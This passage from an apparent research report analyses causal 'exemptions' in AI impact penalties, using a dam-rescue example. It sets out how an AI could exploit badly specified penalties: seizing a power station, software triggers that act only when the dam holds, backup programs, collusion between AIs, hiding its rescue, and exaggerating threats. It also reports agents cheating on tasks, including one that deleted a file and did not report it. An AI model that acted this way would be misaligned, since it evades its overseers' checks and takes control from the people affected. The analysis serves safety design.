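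The design stops working once the AIs can observe each other. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two robots that can move around. Each has to act as if the other were off while watching it work, so it will invent complicated explanations for what it sees, and its behaviour is likely to become undefined. The fixed score is also a problem, because robots that meet can influence whether their partner is on. If the x-AI scores 0 when its partner is on and 1 for a correct coordinate when its partner is off, it gains by switching its partner off.

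A follow-up post, *high impact from low impact continued*, describes what it calls a critical flaw, which is that the x-AI could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if the y-AI is off and does something quite different if the y-AI is on. The penalty applies only to the case where the y-AI is off, so it doesn't restrain what the robot will actually do. The post suggests adding a third term to the AI's score, requiring that a superintelligent observer of the AI's output be unable to work out that the y-AI's state mattered. Armstrong and Levinstein say there is no easy way to rule out artificial concepts that are harmless in one case and disastrous in the other.

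Two further objections apply even if the AIs never meet. A commenter on *reduced impact ai no back channels* argued that AIs working on separate parts of a problem could collude to produce the output one AI would have given for the whole. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), questioned whether the asteroid problem needs this design. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can ask a safe AI that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, even a "correct" coordinate could be dangerous, because it might affect the world through a mechanism nobody intended.

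Splitting the job also has the same flaw as the threat-in-place penalty, because each AI measures its impact in a world where the disaster still happens. Suppose one AI repairs the dam's gates, another repairs its pumps, and the dam needs both. Each would measure its impact assuming that the valley floods, and the flood would hide the impact of seizing the power station. An AI that can only print a coordinate has few ways to exploit this, so the design suits narrow tasks best.

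*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* tries to extend the idea to AIs that build robots. In this case the asteroid might miss anyway, and a well-aimed laser makes a hit ten times less likely. The design relies on variables whose probabilities change by at most a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI is on. A commenter pointed out that a hundredfold increase in the probability of something like nuclear war is not safe. The discussion turned to a limit of 2, and the designers would exempt the deflection by comparing only worlds in which someone announces a week later that the asteroid missed. This again conditions on success, which is reasonable here only because the asteroid had some chance of missing by itself.

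### Paying the AI to keep the job done

Other designs keep the task undivided and change the reward or the baseline. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) distinguishes "task effects", which are part of the AI's objective, from other effects. (Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper.) In the earlier examples, saving the vase from the conveyor belt is a task effect and leaving the front door open on the way to the shops is not, but the AI has no simple way to tell the two kinds apart.

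Vika's main suggestion is to keep the original do-nothing baseline, which allows offsetting of every kind, and to use the reward to protect the task effects. Suppose the AI earns 10 points once for lifting the vase, then loses 1 point for every minute that the vase is intact when it would otherwise have been broken. Once it has the 10 points, it does best to put the vase back. If it instead earns 2 points for every minute that the vase is intact, it gains 1 point a minute overall by leaving the vase alone. Vika thinks it reasonable to rely on the reward for this, since designers have to tell an AI what to achieve anyway.

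The designers could reward the AI for every year that the dam stands. If the reward were large enough, the AI would have no reason to wreck the dam later. But it would still avoid 5 points of penalty by seizing the power station, because the baseline is still a flooded valley.

Lindner and colleagues raise other objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the AI to ignore the harm it does after finishing the task. Many tasks have no state that counts as finished, though this matters less for a dam, because it is clear whether a dam is standing. An AI that keeps receiving reward after the task is done also has a reason to resist being switched off. This seems serious for an AI that guards a valley, since its reward would continue for as long as the dam stood.

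The reward also has to grow with the effects of the rescue. In the discussion of *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a commenter considers an AI that deflects an asteroid. Everything people do afterwards differs from a baseline with no people, so the AI has an incentive to offset what it has done. To remove that incentive, the reward for keeping the Earth safe would have to outweigh a penalty on all later human history.

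### Restarting the baseline at every step

A baseline that restarts at every step removes the AI's reason to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed harm. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so the new baseline includes the broken vase. Designers therefore add rollouts, simulations of what would follow if the AI did nothing more. They compare a rollout that includes the AI's latest action with one that doesn't, and penalize the AI for the broken vase as soon as it lets go.

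Rollouts don't help if the task requires the dangerous step. Vika gives the example of an AI that has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian on the crossing. When the AI accelerates, the rollout shows the car hitting the pedestrian, because the simulated AI never brakes. The AI receives a penalty for this collision whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, it hits the pedestrian by default, so the AI has no incentive to stop, and stopping would probably add to its penalty.

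In another test case, an AI has nearly finished building a nuclear plant but hasn't yet added the safety features. The plant will soon start running, and it will release dangerous radiation if the AI stops now. The release is now part of the baseline, so a step-by-step penalty gives the AI no reason to add the safety features. An earlier penalty might not have helped either, because the AI may have learned of the danger only after doing most of the work.

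For reasons like these, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, recommend running the baseline from the start of the task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead uses the step-by-step version, because that version never penalizes an AI for doing nothing or more than once for the same action.

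Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss a compromise in which the AI plans over a fixed period and the baseline covers the same period. The AI can still offset its effects within the period, and the penalty misses harm that arrives afterward. Naiff and Goel are fairly relaxed about short-term offsetting, which includes closing doors. They worry more about an AI that reverses changes from long ago, because people may have made decisions based on those changes. The compromise doesn't solve the dam problem, since a flood due in the same period as the repair would still hide the seizure.

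### Resetting the baseline when the dam is safe

Vika also suggests restarting the baseline only when the AI receives its reward. Until then, the penalty compares the world with one in which the AI never acted. Afterwards, it compares the world with one in which the AI did nothing from the moment of the reward onward. In the vase example, the AI earns its reward by taking the vase off the belt. From then on the baseline contains a safe vase, so putting it back on the belt counts as damage. The shopping AI hasn't earned its reward when it leaves the house, so its baseline still has a closed door, and it has a reason to close the real one.

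The reset needs a reward that arrives only on success, not for progress along the way. It also needs rollouts at the reset and at the end of the task, to detect delayed harm. It doesn't work well with rewarding the AI for every year, or every minute, that the dam stands, because each reward would reset the baseline. With frequent rewards, the result would be much like restarting the baseline at every step.

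In the dam example, suppose the AI gets its reward when it finishes the repair, before the flood would have come. It is penalized at the reset for the difference between the valley's future as things stand and its future if the AI had never acted, and again at the end for whatever it has changed since the reset. The last column of the table leaves out the penalty at the reset, as designers might do to exempt the rescue.

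| What the AI does, in order | No reset | Reset | Reset, with no penalty for what came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the dam | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Repairs the dam, then seizes the station | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Seizes the station, then repairs the dam | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Seizes the station, repairs the dam, then gives the station back | 15 | 15 | 5 |

The reset adds 5 points for a seizure after the rescue, as the designers want. But if the AI takes the station before the rescue, the seizure adds no penalty, because the baseline at the reset is still the flooded valley. After the reset, the AI's possession of the station is part of the baseline, so giving the station back adds 5 points. The AI can also choose when to finish the repair, so it can do everything else it wants first. A baseline that restarts at every step, with rollouts, gives the same totals as the ordinary reset.

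Dropping the penalty at the reset exempts the rescue, but it also exempts everything else the AI did beforehand, including causing a blackout in a city that the flood would never have reached. Just making the repair then scores the same as seizing the station first.

Counting impact only until the task is done would be worse. An AI could build a time bomb, finish its task, and let the bomb go off after the counting has stopped. Measuring impact only on one distant date doesn't help. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI: no back channels* suggested that an advanced AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year before that date resetting things.

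When a commenter asked whether a bad baseline should be treated differently from a good one, Vika replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment. With a known threat, though, the designers need to judge only that the dam should hold.

They could therefore reset only the dam. When the repair succeeds, the baseline would change from a broken dam to a sound one, but the council would still control the station in the baseline, as it did at the start. If the penalty measures the final result against this baseline, the repair adds nothing and keeping the station adds 5 points, no matter when the AI took it. If the AI gives the station back, the penalty is zero. This is the same as the threat-removed penalty, at least when the repair succeeds. It also again needs a model of how the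 valley would have fared with a sound dam and an idle AI. The ordinary reset needs no such model of the past, because it starts from the valley as the AI has left it.

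## Defining the threat and its removal as a variable

The penalties built from a causal graph depend on what the designers choose as the threat variable. So far the dam has had only two conditions, holding and failing. But a dam can hold for many reasons, and the reason may affect what happens to the valley.

### The many ways a dam can hold

Suppose the AI can save the dam either by reinforcing its wall or by draining the reservoir behind it. Either way, the dam holds and the thousand households stay. But the valley's farms take their water from the reservoir, so draining it ruins the harvest. Let a difference in the harvest add 6 points to the penalty.

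The threat-removed penalty compares each plan with V(ā, 1), the valley with an idle AI and a dam that holds. If D is the only variable in the graph that describes the dam, V(ā, 1) could mean two things, because the reservoir could be full or empty. The penalties depend on which the designers assume:

| What the AI does | Penalty if the comparison world has a sound wall and a full reservoir | Penalty if the comparison world has an empty reservoir |
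|---|---|---|
| Reinforces the wall | 0 | 6 |
| Drains the reservoir | 6 | 0 |

If the comparison world has an empty reservoir, the AI loses 6 points for leaving the farms their water.

Statisticians know this as the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery, where the result may depend on who operates. They write the outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the version, in this case the surgeon. The version makes no difference if Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every pair of versions k and k′. This can be true for one outcome and false for another. Reinforcing the wall and draining the reservoir lead to the same number of households but different harvests.

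The threat variable is a mediator, and a mediator can also have versions, meaning different ways of reaching the same value. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a trial that compared a rehabilitation programme with advice alone. The mediator was physical activity, which the researchers classified as "low" or "high". They therefore had to assume that every way of bringing a patient to a given level would have the same effect on how well the patient's legs worked. According to the article, this was at best approximately true. Classifying dams as holding or failing requires the same kind of assumption.

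### What a more detailed variable exempts

The obvious remedy is to give the threat variable more values. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl recommends something similar. Some epidemiologists had argued that studies of obesity and mortality don't measure a meaningful causal effect, because two ways of reaching the same body mass index can lead to different risks of death. Pearl replies that the index is a coarse stand-in for many factors, which together can have a well-defined effect even if some are hard to measure.

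For the dam, let the threat variable N have three values: the dam fails, it holds with a full reservoir, or it holds with an empty one. This removes the ambiguity in setting N. But the harvest now depends on N, and the exempt penalties set N to the same value in both worlds. A ruined harvest therefore occurs in both worlds or in neither, and cancels out. The penalty is 0 whether the AI reinforces the wall or drains the reservoir.

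In medicine, the main drawback of a more detailed variable is that researchers have to measure more. In an exemption, the AI can also change each added detail without penalty, and it could use those details to carry effects unrelated to the dam.

How much detail the designers need depends on which outcomes they penalise. According to *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, many researchers accept a variable as a possible cause of an outcome only if interventions on it are well defined with respect to that outcome. Two values of N are enough for the households, but the harvest requires a third. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty covers millions or billions of variables, and *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* points out that a treatment typically has many variations if one looks closely enough. The price of the concrete and the crews' overtime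 would each affect at least one of the penalised variables. A threat variable that was unambiguous for every outcome would have to describe nearly everything the AI did at the dam, so the exemption would cover nearly all of it.

Designers can avoid this by keeping the threat variable coarse and specifying a version only for the comparison world. They might specify that in that world the wall is sound and the reservoir is full, as they were last year. The reservoir's level then stays outside the exempt route, so the AI loses 6 points for draining it.

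They could instead specify a mixture of versions. VanderWeele and Hernan note that a patient who can't choose a surgeon may care most about the average result across surgeons. If the comparison world has a full reservoir in 70% of cases and an empty one in 30%, reinforcing the wall adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points and draining the reservoir adds 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. This resembles Yudkowsky's tentative suggestion of comparing a plan with most other ways of doing the task. But Arbital also says that an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would have larger consequences. In the dam example, the mixture similarly penalises the AI for choosing the better repair. A single version would avoid this penalty, but someone would have to choose it well.

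### Whether a rescue causes everything that follows

A designer might try to avoid these choices by exempting whatever the rescue causes. The but-for test is too broad for this because it would exempt everything the AI ever does in the valley. A stricter test of causation might exempt less.

Philosophers call cases like saving the dam double prevention. The repair prevents a flood that would have prevented the households from staying. In a wartime example from Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, with Billy escorting her in a fighter plane. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and Suzy goes on to bomb the target. Without Billy's shot, the bombing would not have happened. But the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, and no physical process connects it to her plane. When Hall informally asked people whether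 Billy's shot caused the bombing, their answers varied a lot.

Hall explains this by distinguishing two meanings of "cause". One is dependence, meaning the second event wouldn't have happened without the first. The other is production, meaning the first event helps bring about the second through a continuous chain of events. Most causes meet both conditions, but Billy's shot meets only the first.

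Hall applies the same distinction to a forest fire. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets it alight. The rain doesn't produce the June fire, but the fire depends on it, because without the rain there would have been no forest left to burn.

If the AI shuts down the valley's newspaper a year after the repair, the closure depends on the repair, just as the June fire depends on the April rain, but the AI's later order produces it. If the exemption covered only what the repair produces, the AI would be penalised for closing the newspaper, as the designers want. But it would also be penalised for the thousand households remaining in the valley, because the repair doesn't produce their presence and only prevents a flood that would have driven them out. An exemption based on production would therefore cover the new concrete but almost none of the benefits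 of the rescue. Basing it on dependence would cover those benefits, but also every later abuse.

Philosophers disagree about whether double prevention is real causation. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, argues that it isn't and calls it "quasi-causation". Jonathan Schaffer disagrees, saying that it gives us everything we could want from causation. In one of his examples, someone fires a gun by pulling the trigger, which can clearly cause a shot. The trigger works by removing something that was preventing the shot, a catch that was holding back a spring.

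The gun example makes it hard to maintain that the repair didn't cause the households to be there. But an exemption based on Schaffer's view would again rely on dependence, and the newspaper's closure depends on the repair just as the households' presence does. Designers also can't expect philosophers to settle the matter soon. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) reviews the main theories and finds that none gives a complete analysis of causation.

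### The falling boulder

Another way to narrow the exemption would be to deny that causation is transitive. Transitivity means that whenever a causes b and b causes c, a also causes c. The repair helps cause the newspaper's survival, and the newspaper couldn't have closed that year if it hadn't survived, so transitivity would make the repair a cause of the closure.

In *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, Hitchcock (2001) argues that causation is not transitive, using an example from a draft of Hall's paper. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it seems absurd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

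Hitchcock explains this with a structural causal model. Let B = 1 if the boulder falls, Q = 1 if the hiker ducks, and S = 1 if the hiker survives. The hiker ducks exactly when the boulder falls, so Q = B. The hiker survives if the boulder doesn't fall or the hiker ducks.

```
B ────→ Q ────→ S
│               ↑
└───────────────┘
```

Hitchcock tests one route from a cause to an outcome by changing the cause while holding any variables on the other routes at their actual values. The route is "active" if the outcome changes. One event causes another if an active route connects them in an appropriate model.

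The direct route from B to S is inactive, because a hiker who ducks survives with or without the boulder. The route through Q is inactive too. The direct route has no variable to hold fixed, so we test the route through Q by removing the boulder, and the hiker still survives.

This test doesn't solve the newspaper problem. If we hold fixed the AI's decision to close any newspaper it finds in the valley and remove the repair, the flood destroys the newspaper and the AI has nothing to close. The route from the repair to the closure is therefore active. Hitchcock's argument blocks chains whose first event makes no difference to the last, but the repair does make a difference to whether the AI can close a newspaper.

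The test also depends on which variables the model contains. Hitchcock adds one for whether the boulder reaches a point a metre from the hiker's head. If we hold that variable at its actual value and imagine that the boulder never fell, the hiker has no warning, doesn't duck, and dies when the boulder somehow appears a metre away. In this larger model, the route through ducking is active, and the falling boulder saved the hiker's life.

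Hitchcock rejects the larger model because a boulder that appears in mid-air is too far-fetched, and accepts that choosing a model is partly pragmatic. A pragmatic choice may be good enough for explaining everyday judgements, but it would be risky in an exemption, because an AI that drew its own graph could change its penalty by adding a variable, without changing anything in the valley.

If the AI had done nothing and the dam had been sound, the newspaper would still be publishing, so the AI incurs the threat-removed penalty for shutting it down. Applying this penalty doesn't require deciding whether the repair caused the closure.

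### Reducing a threat from 10% to 1%

Few threats are as certain as the flood in the original example. Suppose the dam has a 10% chance of failing this year, and repairing it lowers the chance to 1%. Out of 100 such valleys, 90 dams would have held anyway, the repair saves 9, and one fails in spite of the repair. The original rules give these average penalties:

| Plan | Plain penalty | Threat in place | Threat removed | Matched threat |
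|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the dam | 1.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the dam and seize the station | 5.4 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.95 |

The plain penalty for the repair is 0.09 × 15 = 1.35, because the repair changes the outcome in only 9 of 100 valleys. If the AI also seizes the station, the council loses control in the 90 valleys where it would otherwise have kept it, which adds 90 × 5 points. The 9 rescued valleys add 9 × 10 points for their households. The average penalty over the 100 valleys is then 5.4.

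All four penalties now discourage the seizure. With these numbers, the plain penalty gives the AI a reason to seize the station only if the dam has more than about a 50% chance of failing without the AI. Below that, the council keeps its station in most baseline outcomes, so the chance of a flood does little to lower the penalty for seizing it.

But the plain penalty still discourages the repair. The repair raises the expected task score by 0.09T and incurs a penalty of 1.35μ, so it is worthwhile only if μ is below T/15. This limit is the same as when the flood was certain, because the benefit and the penalty have shrunk by the same factor. The three exempt penalties remove the limit.

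The designers also have to decide whether the threat variable is the flood or the risk of a flood. Suppose house prices rise as soon as an inspector declares the dam safer, and that rise would add 2 points to the AI's penalty unless exempt. Prices respond to the risk, whether or not a flood would have come, so the rise is exempt only if the threat variable is the risk. Arbital suggests defining it that way, since it lists a lower probability of disaster among the consequences that should not count heavily against an AI.

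Using the risk is also difficult because nobody can see whether a particular repair was needed. In one version of Hall's story, the enemy's base would have ordered the pilot home, so the pilot was never a threat to Suzy. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight are the same as before, and only the base's plans differ. Similarly, a dam that stands after a repair looks the same whether or not the repair saved it. The exemption therefore depends on someone's estimate of the risk, and an AI that supplies the estimate has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

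A residual risk also makes "removed" harder to define. Setting D = 1 describes a dam that can't fail, which no repair achieves. Farquhar and colleagues can draw the replacement value of a delicate variable from a probability distribution. Designers could do the same here by letting the dam hold in 99% of cases in both worlds. Seizing the station would then add 4.95 points. If disconnecting the flood sirens would kill 40 people in a flood, it would add 0.4, whereas the threat-removed penalty ignores it. Designers would have to fix the 99% in advance so the AI couldn't change the comparison by doing a worse repair.

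### Threats that come back

If the dam is at risk every spring, the graph needs a new threat variable for each year (D₁, D₂ and so on). These are easy to add because Farquhar and colleagues' model already gives the delicate state a separate value at each step. But the threat-removed penalty compares the AI's valley with one in which the AI has done nothing and the dam has survived every spring, which becomes less realistic over time. With a 10% risk each year, only about 12 in 100 unrepaired dams would still be standing after 20 years, and about 1 in 200 after 50 years.

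The AI's actions in one year can also affect the threat in the next. Suppose it seizes the power station this year and uses the electricity to pump water out of the reservoir next spring. The seizure then directly affects the council's control of the station and also helps save the dam. *Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives a formula for mediators that change over time, which allows for variables like the seizure. But designers would again lack the data to use it.

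### Threats that nobody named in advance

Some designers may want an AI that prevents any catastrophe that arises, but they can't calculate an exempt penalty for a threat that isn't in the graph. They could add one general variable for "no catastrophe happens", but this would be even more ambiguous than "the dam holds". A world might avoid catastrophe because it is peaceful and well run, or because an AI watches everyone in it.

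Designers could instead add a threat variable whenever a new danger appears. Farquhar and colleagues concede that even their method is hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers have to draw a causal graph and define its variables, and it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. They also have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call "a complicated ethical decision".

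A mistake about the variables is more dangerous in an exemption than in a path-specific objective. If designers using a path-specific objective mark too much of the world as delicate, the AI ignores some harmless ways of earning reward and does its job less well. In an exemption, calling too many things threats lets the AI cause more changes without penalty.

Letting the AI add the variable itself is risky, even though it may be the first to notice a new danger. It could name a threat whenever an exemption would help it, or create a threat in order to remove it. Requiring the operators' approval helps, but the AI then has an instrumental control incentive on their decision, because a longer list of threats can lower its penalty.

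One safeguard would be to score the AI's warning under the list of threats from before the warning. If the operators agreed that the danger was real, they would add the variable and assign the rescue as a new task. An AI that cared only about its current task would then gain nothing by exaggerating. It would also gain nothing by warning accurately, so the operators would have to reward accuracy separately. An AI that planned across several tasks could still benefit from a false alarm.

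Approval also takes time. The operators might have years to discuss an asteroid, but only hours to respond to an attack by a hostile AI. They could prepare by approving broad kinds of threat in advance, each with a description of what the world would be like without it. Those descriptions would be coarse, and the operators would have to write them before knowing which ways of stopping the threat would be available.

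## How unrelated effects can pass through the exempt route

An exemption lets the AI cause certain effects without losing points, but the AI still needs a reason to cause them. If its only job is to save one dam, it scores T whether or not it takes the power station. With no penalty for taking the station, the two plans score the same, and the AI might just as easily leave the station alone.

An open-ended duty to prevent catastrophes gives the AI a reason to take the station. Suppose the AI must also protect twenty other dams in later years, and earns T for each one that holds. It has a 90% chance of saving each dam, or 99% if it has the station's electricity. The station is then worth 20 × 0.09T = 1.8T to the AI. If the AI is penalized 5μ for taking the station, it will still take it whenever μ is below 0.36T. If taking the station is exempt from the penalty, the AI will take it whatever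 the value of μ.

Capping the reward helps only when the penalty covers the seizure. Armstrong and Levinstein require an upper limit on the task score, but a duty that gives T for every dam has no such limit, because there is no end to the dams. Suppose the designers cap the total reward at T and award it in proportion to the share of later dams that hold. The station is then worth only 0.09T, and a 5-point penalty deters the AI from seizing it at any μ above 0.018T. If the seizure is exempt, the AI still takes the station, because it gains 0.09T and incurs no penalty for doing so.

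Like electricity, money, computing power, legal authority and public trust would help against most threats, so an AI that has to stop whatever comes next has a use for almost any resource. The path from its decision through the station to the next dam, and then to its score, meets the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive. If an agent has such an incentive on a variable and influences it, Farquhar and colleagues treat that influence as intentional, whatever algorithm the agent runs on. An exemption doesn't remove the incentive, so it has to withstand deliberate exploitation as well as accidents.

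If the AI plans across several tasks, the penalty can give it a motive to control its surroundings so that its later penalties are smaller. Arbital describes an AI that paints cars with nanomachines, which then quietly set up a weather-control system so that the AI's later actions disturb the weather less. An AI that guards dams could similarly reduce its later penalties by controlling the valley so closely that residents could not react to the next repair.

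According to Arbital, an AI under an imperfect impact measure can be expected to look for loopholes in the definition. When a penalty rules out the best plan, the next best may be a very similar plan that doesn't count as an impact. Some current AI agents exploit badly designed scores. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the high end, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports Gray Swan's figure of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, told to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

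The confidence intervals are wide, but not nearly wide enough to explain a gap of that size. In separate experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. None of these results test a causal exemption, but they make it reasonable to ask what an AI could do with a badly specified one. The four routes below, and their scores, are this report's own attempt at an answer.

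### A rescue that brings control with it

Suppose the AI saves the dam by installing new floodgates. The power station runs on the water that the gates let through, so whoever operates the gates controls the station. The AI can install gates that the council can operate, or gates that only the AI can operate. Either kind saves the dam and the thousand households.

The designers have to decide where the gates belong in the causal graph. They might make them part of the threat variable, which would then have three values: the dam fails, it holds with council-operated gates, or it holds with AI-operated gates. A careful designer could easily choose this, since "the dam holds" is ambiguous without some mention of how. Or the designers might give the gates a variable of their own, G, and let the threat variable D record only whether the dam holds:

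```
A ────→ G ────→ D ────→ H
        │       │
        │       ↓
        └─────→ C
```

The penalties for installing gates that only the AI can operate are:

| Penalty | Gates inside the threat variable | Gates as a separate variable |
|---|---|---|
| Threat in place | 0 | 0 |
| Threat removed | 0 | 5 |
| Matched threat | 0 | 5 |

In the first column, the council's loss of control cancels out, just as the ruined harvest did when the threat variable recorded the reservoir's level. In the second column, the threat-removed penalty compares the AI's valley with one where the dam holds, the AI is idle and the council still operates the old gates. The council has lost the station only in the AI's valley, which adds 5 points. The matched penalty gives the same result because the plan does save the dam. The threat-in-place penalty doesn't count the loss in either column, since the flood destroys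 the station in both of the worlds it compares.

For the threat-removed and matched penalties, the error is in the graph. The valley, the gates and the formula are the same in both columns, which differ only in where the designers drew the gates on the graph. The harm is part of how the AI does its task, as it is with the pink paint that goes on replicating.

An AI might choose these gates even if it had no use for the station. For example, they might take a day less to install. If the exemption ignored who operated the gates, the AI would then have no reason to choose the slower kind.

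### Why the gate is a recanting witness

Drawing the gates separately makes the penalty harder to estimate. G affects council control by two routes, an exempt one through the dam and a non-exempt one that bypasses it, so G is a recanting witness by the criterion of Avin and colleagues.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* makes the conflict visible by writing the witness into the formula. For the comparison world of the matched penalty, council control becomes

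C(G(ā), D(G(a)))

G appears twice, with different values. The old gates, G(ā), determine who controls the station, and the new gates, G(a), determine whether the dam holds. The designers can still calculate the answer from known rules, as in the table, but they may not be able to find it from experiments alone.

For example, suppose that human engineers would install new gates if the AI did nothing. Whoever does the work, half of all valleys end up with gates that the council can't operate, and only those gates are strong enough to hold the dam. As with the patients' nausea, experiments can't show whether the same valleys would get the strong gates from the AI and from the engineers, or whether each valley would get them from only one of the two. The matched penalty depends on the answer:

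- If the same valleys get strong gates either way, the AI changes nothing and the penalty is 0.
- If each valley gets them from only one of the two, the AI's strong gates save the dam in half of the valleys, and there the engineers would have left the council in control. The penalty is 5 points in that half and 0 in the rest, where the dam fails in both worlds. The average is 2.5.

As with the road closure, the threat-removed penalty avoids this problem if the designers compare average outcomes and record which gates each valley has.

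Splitting the gates into two variables, such as their strength and lock, doesn't always remove the conflict for the matched penalty. Strength would lie on the exempt route and the lock on the other, so neither would be a recanting witness. But the same supplier might determine both, and the designers might have no record of the supplier. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the criterion to recanting districts, which are groups of variables that share hidden causes. The strength and the lock would form such a group, so experiments could again fail to determine the penalty.

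### Arrangements that wait for the dam to hold

The AI could also arrange to gain control of the power station later. Suppose it repairs the dam and installs software at the station. On 1 June the software checks the water level and, if the dam is still standing, transfers the controls to the AI.

The threat-in-place penalty is 0, because the dam fails in both of the worlds it compares and the software never acts. The threat-removed and matched penalties are both 5. An ordinary seizure gets the same three scores, but designers can make the threat-in-place penalty detect it by adding the seizure itself to the list of outcomes. That doesn't help with the software, because nobody seizes anything until the dam has held.

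A trigger of this kind can also reach places that the flood can't. The threat-in-place penalty would normally count a blackout in a city on higher ground, which survives whatever happens to the dam. Suppose the blackout adds 20 points, and that the AI gains from it because the city's electricity goes to the AI's other projects. Suppose also that the repair fails one time in ten. The AI can now choose what sets off the blackout:

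| When the blackout happens | How often | Threat in place | Threat removed | Matched threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether or not the dam holds | Always | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only if the dam holds | 90% | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Only if the dam fails | 10% | 20 | 0 | 2 |

If the AI ties the blackout to the dam's survival, the blackout happens nine times out of ten and incurs no threat-in-place penalty. The penalty's earlier weakness applied only to things in the disaster's path, but a trigger extends that weakness to anything the AI can make depend on the dam.

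The graph correctly shows that the blackout depends on both the software and the dam, so the fault lies in the formula. The threat-in-place penalty scores the plan in a world where the dam fails, but a successful plan prevents that failure, so the AI can put all the harm in the world where the dam holds. The threat-removed penalty scores the plan in a world where the dam holds. When the repair works, this scored world matches the real one, so the AI can't make a trigger that tells the two apart.

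The last row of the table is the exception, because the threat-removed penalty misses a blackout that happens only if the repair fails. The AI has much less to gain from this, but an AI with twenty dams to protect could install the same software at each, and two of the twenty would fail on average.

Armstrong and Levinstein found the same structure while trying to extend their design with two AIs and a laser, in which each AI limits its impact only for the case where the other is off. Let X mean that the other AI is on. One concept of low impact that would pass is that nothing happens if X is false and a nuclear war starts if X is true. The impact is low when X is false, which is the only case the AI considers. If X instead means that the dam holds, this has the same structure as the case of the AI's software, but with a worse outcome.

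Such a concept looks artificial because it joins two unrelated cases with an "if". Armstrong and Levinstein cite a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why such concepts are hard to exclude. In a simplified version, something is "grue" if it is green until a certain date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until then and green afterwards. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green in an equally contrived way, as grue until that date and bleen afterwards, so whether a concept contains an "if" depends on the words one starts with.

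The designers can't forbid all plans that contain conditions, either. Floodgates that close when the water rises follow a condition, and so does an insurance policy that pays out after a flood. The AI's software differs from these in what it does, but a rule about the plan's form would ignore that difference.

### A trigger inside the comparison world

The threat-removed penalty applies to the software only because the comparison world doesn't contain it. Arbital describes a way around this, which it credits to Stuart Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and each would take over all of it if the other stopped. Each can reason that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same work, so its own impact is close to zero, even though together they may have a very large impact. Arbital adds that a single AI might build its own backup.

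In the valley, the AI could repair the dam this year and leave behind a program that will seize the power station in any later year when the dam stands and the AI is idle. The AI stays active this year, so the program does nothing and the council keeps its station. If the penalty covers only this year, it is 0. Next year, the AI takes the station itself. The designers compare this with a valley where the dam holds and the AI does nothing from the start of that year. There, the program seizes the station because the AI is idle, so the council loses control in both cases and the penalty is 0 again.

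The fault is again in the part of the formula that defines doing nothing. A penalty that looked several years ahead could count the program when the AI installs it. But as Arbital points out, an AI that tries to reduce its impact across tasks has a reason to influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

### What grateful residents do

So far the AI has taken the power station by its own action or through a program. The residents might instead learn that it repaired the dam and vote to give it the station in thanks. The AI could also make the repair at night and tell nobody, in which case the council keeps the station.

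| Plan | Threat in place | Threat removed | Matched threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rescue, followed by the gift | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Secret rescue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threat-removed penalty compares the open rescue with a valley where the dam holds and the AI has done nothing. The residents of that valley have nobody to thank, so the council keeps the station, and the gift of the station after an open rescue counts as a 5-point change. After a secret rescue the council also keeps the station, so the penalty is 0. An AI with no use for the station therefore does better by hiding the rescue, at any positive μ.

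If the station is worth 1.8T to the AI, it hides the rescue when μ is above 0.36T and seeks credit for it when μ is lower. An AI seeking credit might also delay the repair until the water had almost reached the top of the wall, when the residents would be most grateful.

Keeping the rescue secret would lower the AI's penalty even if the residents kept their station, because people's reactions to the news also count as impact. But nobody could then check the work. If the council's engineers believed that the old dam had survived without help, they might decide that it needed less maintenance.

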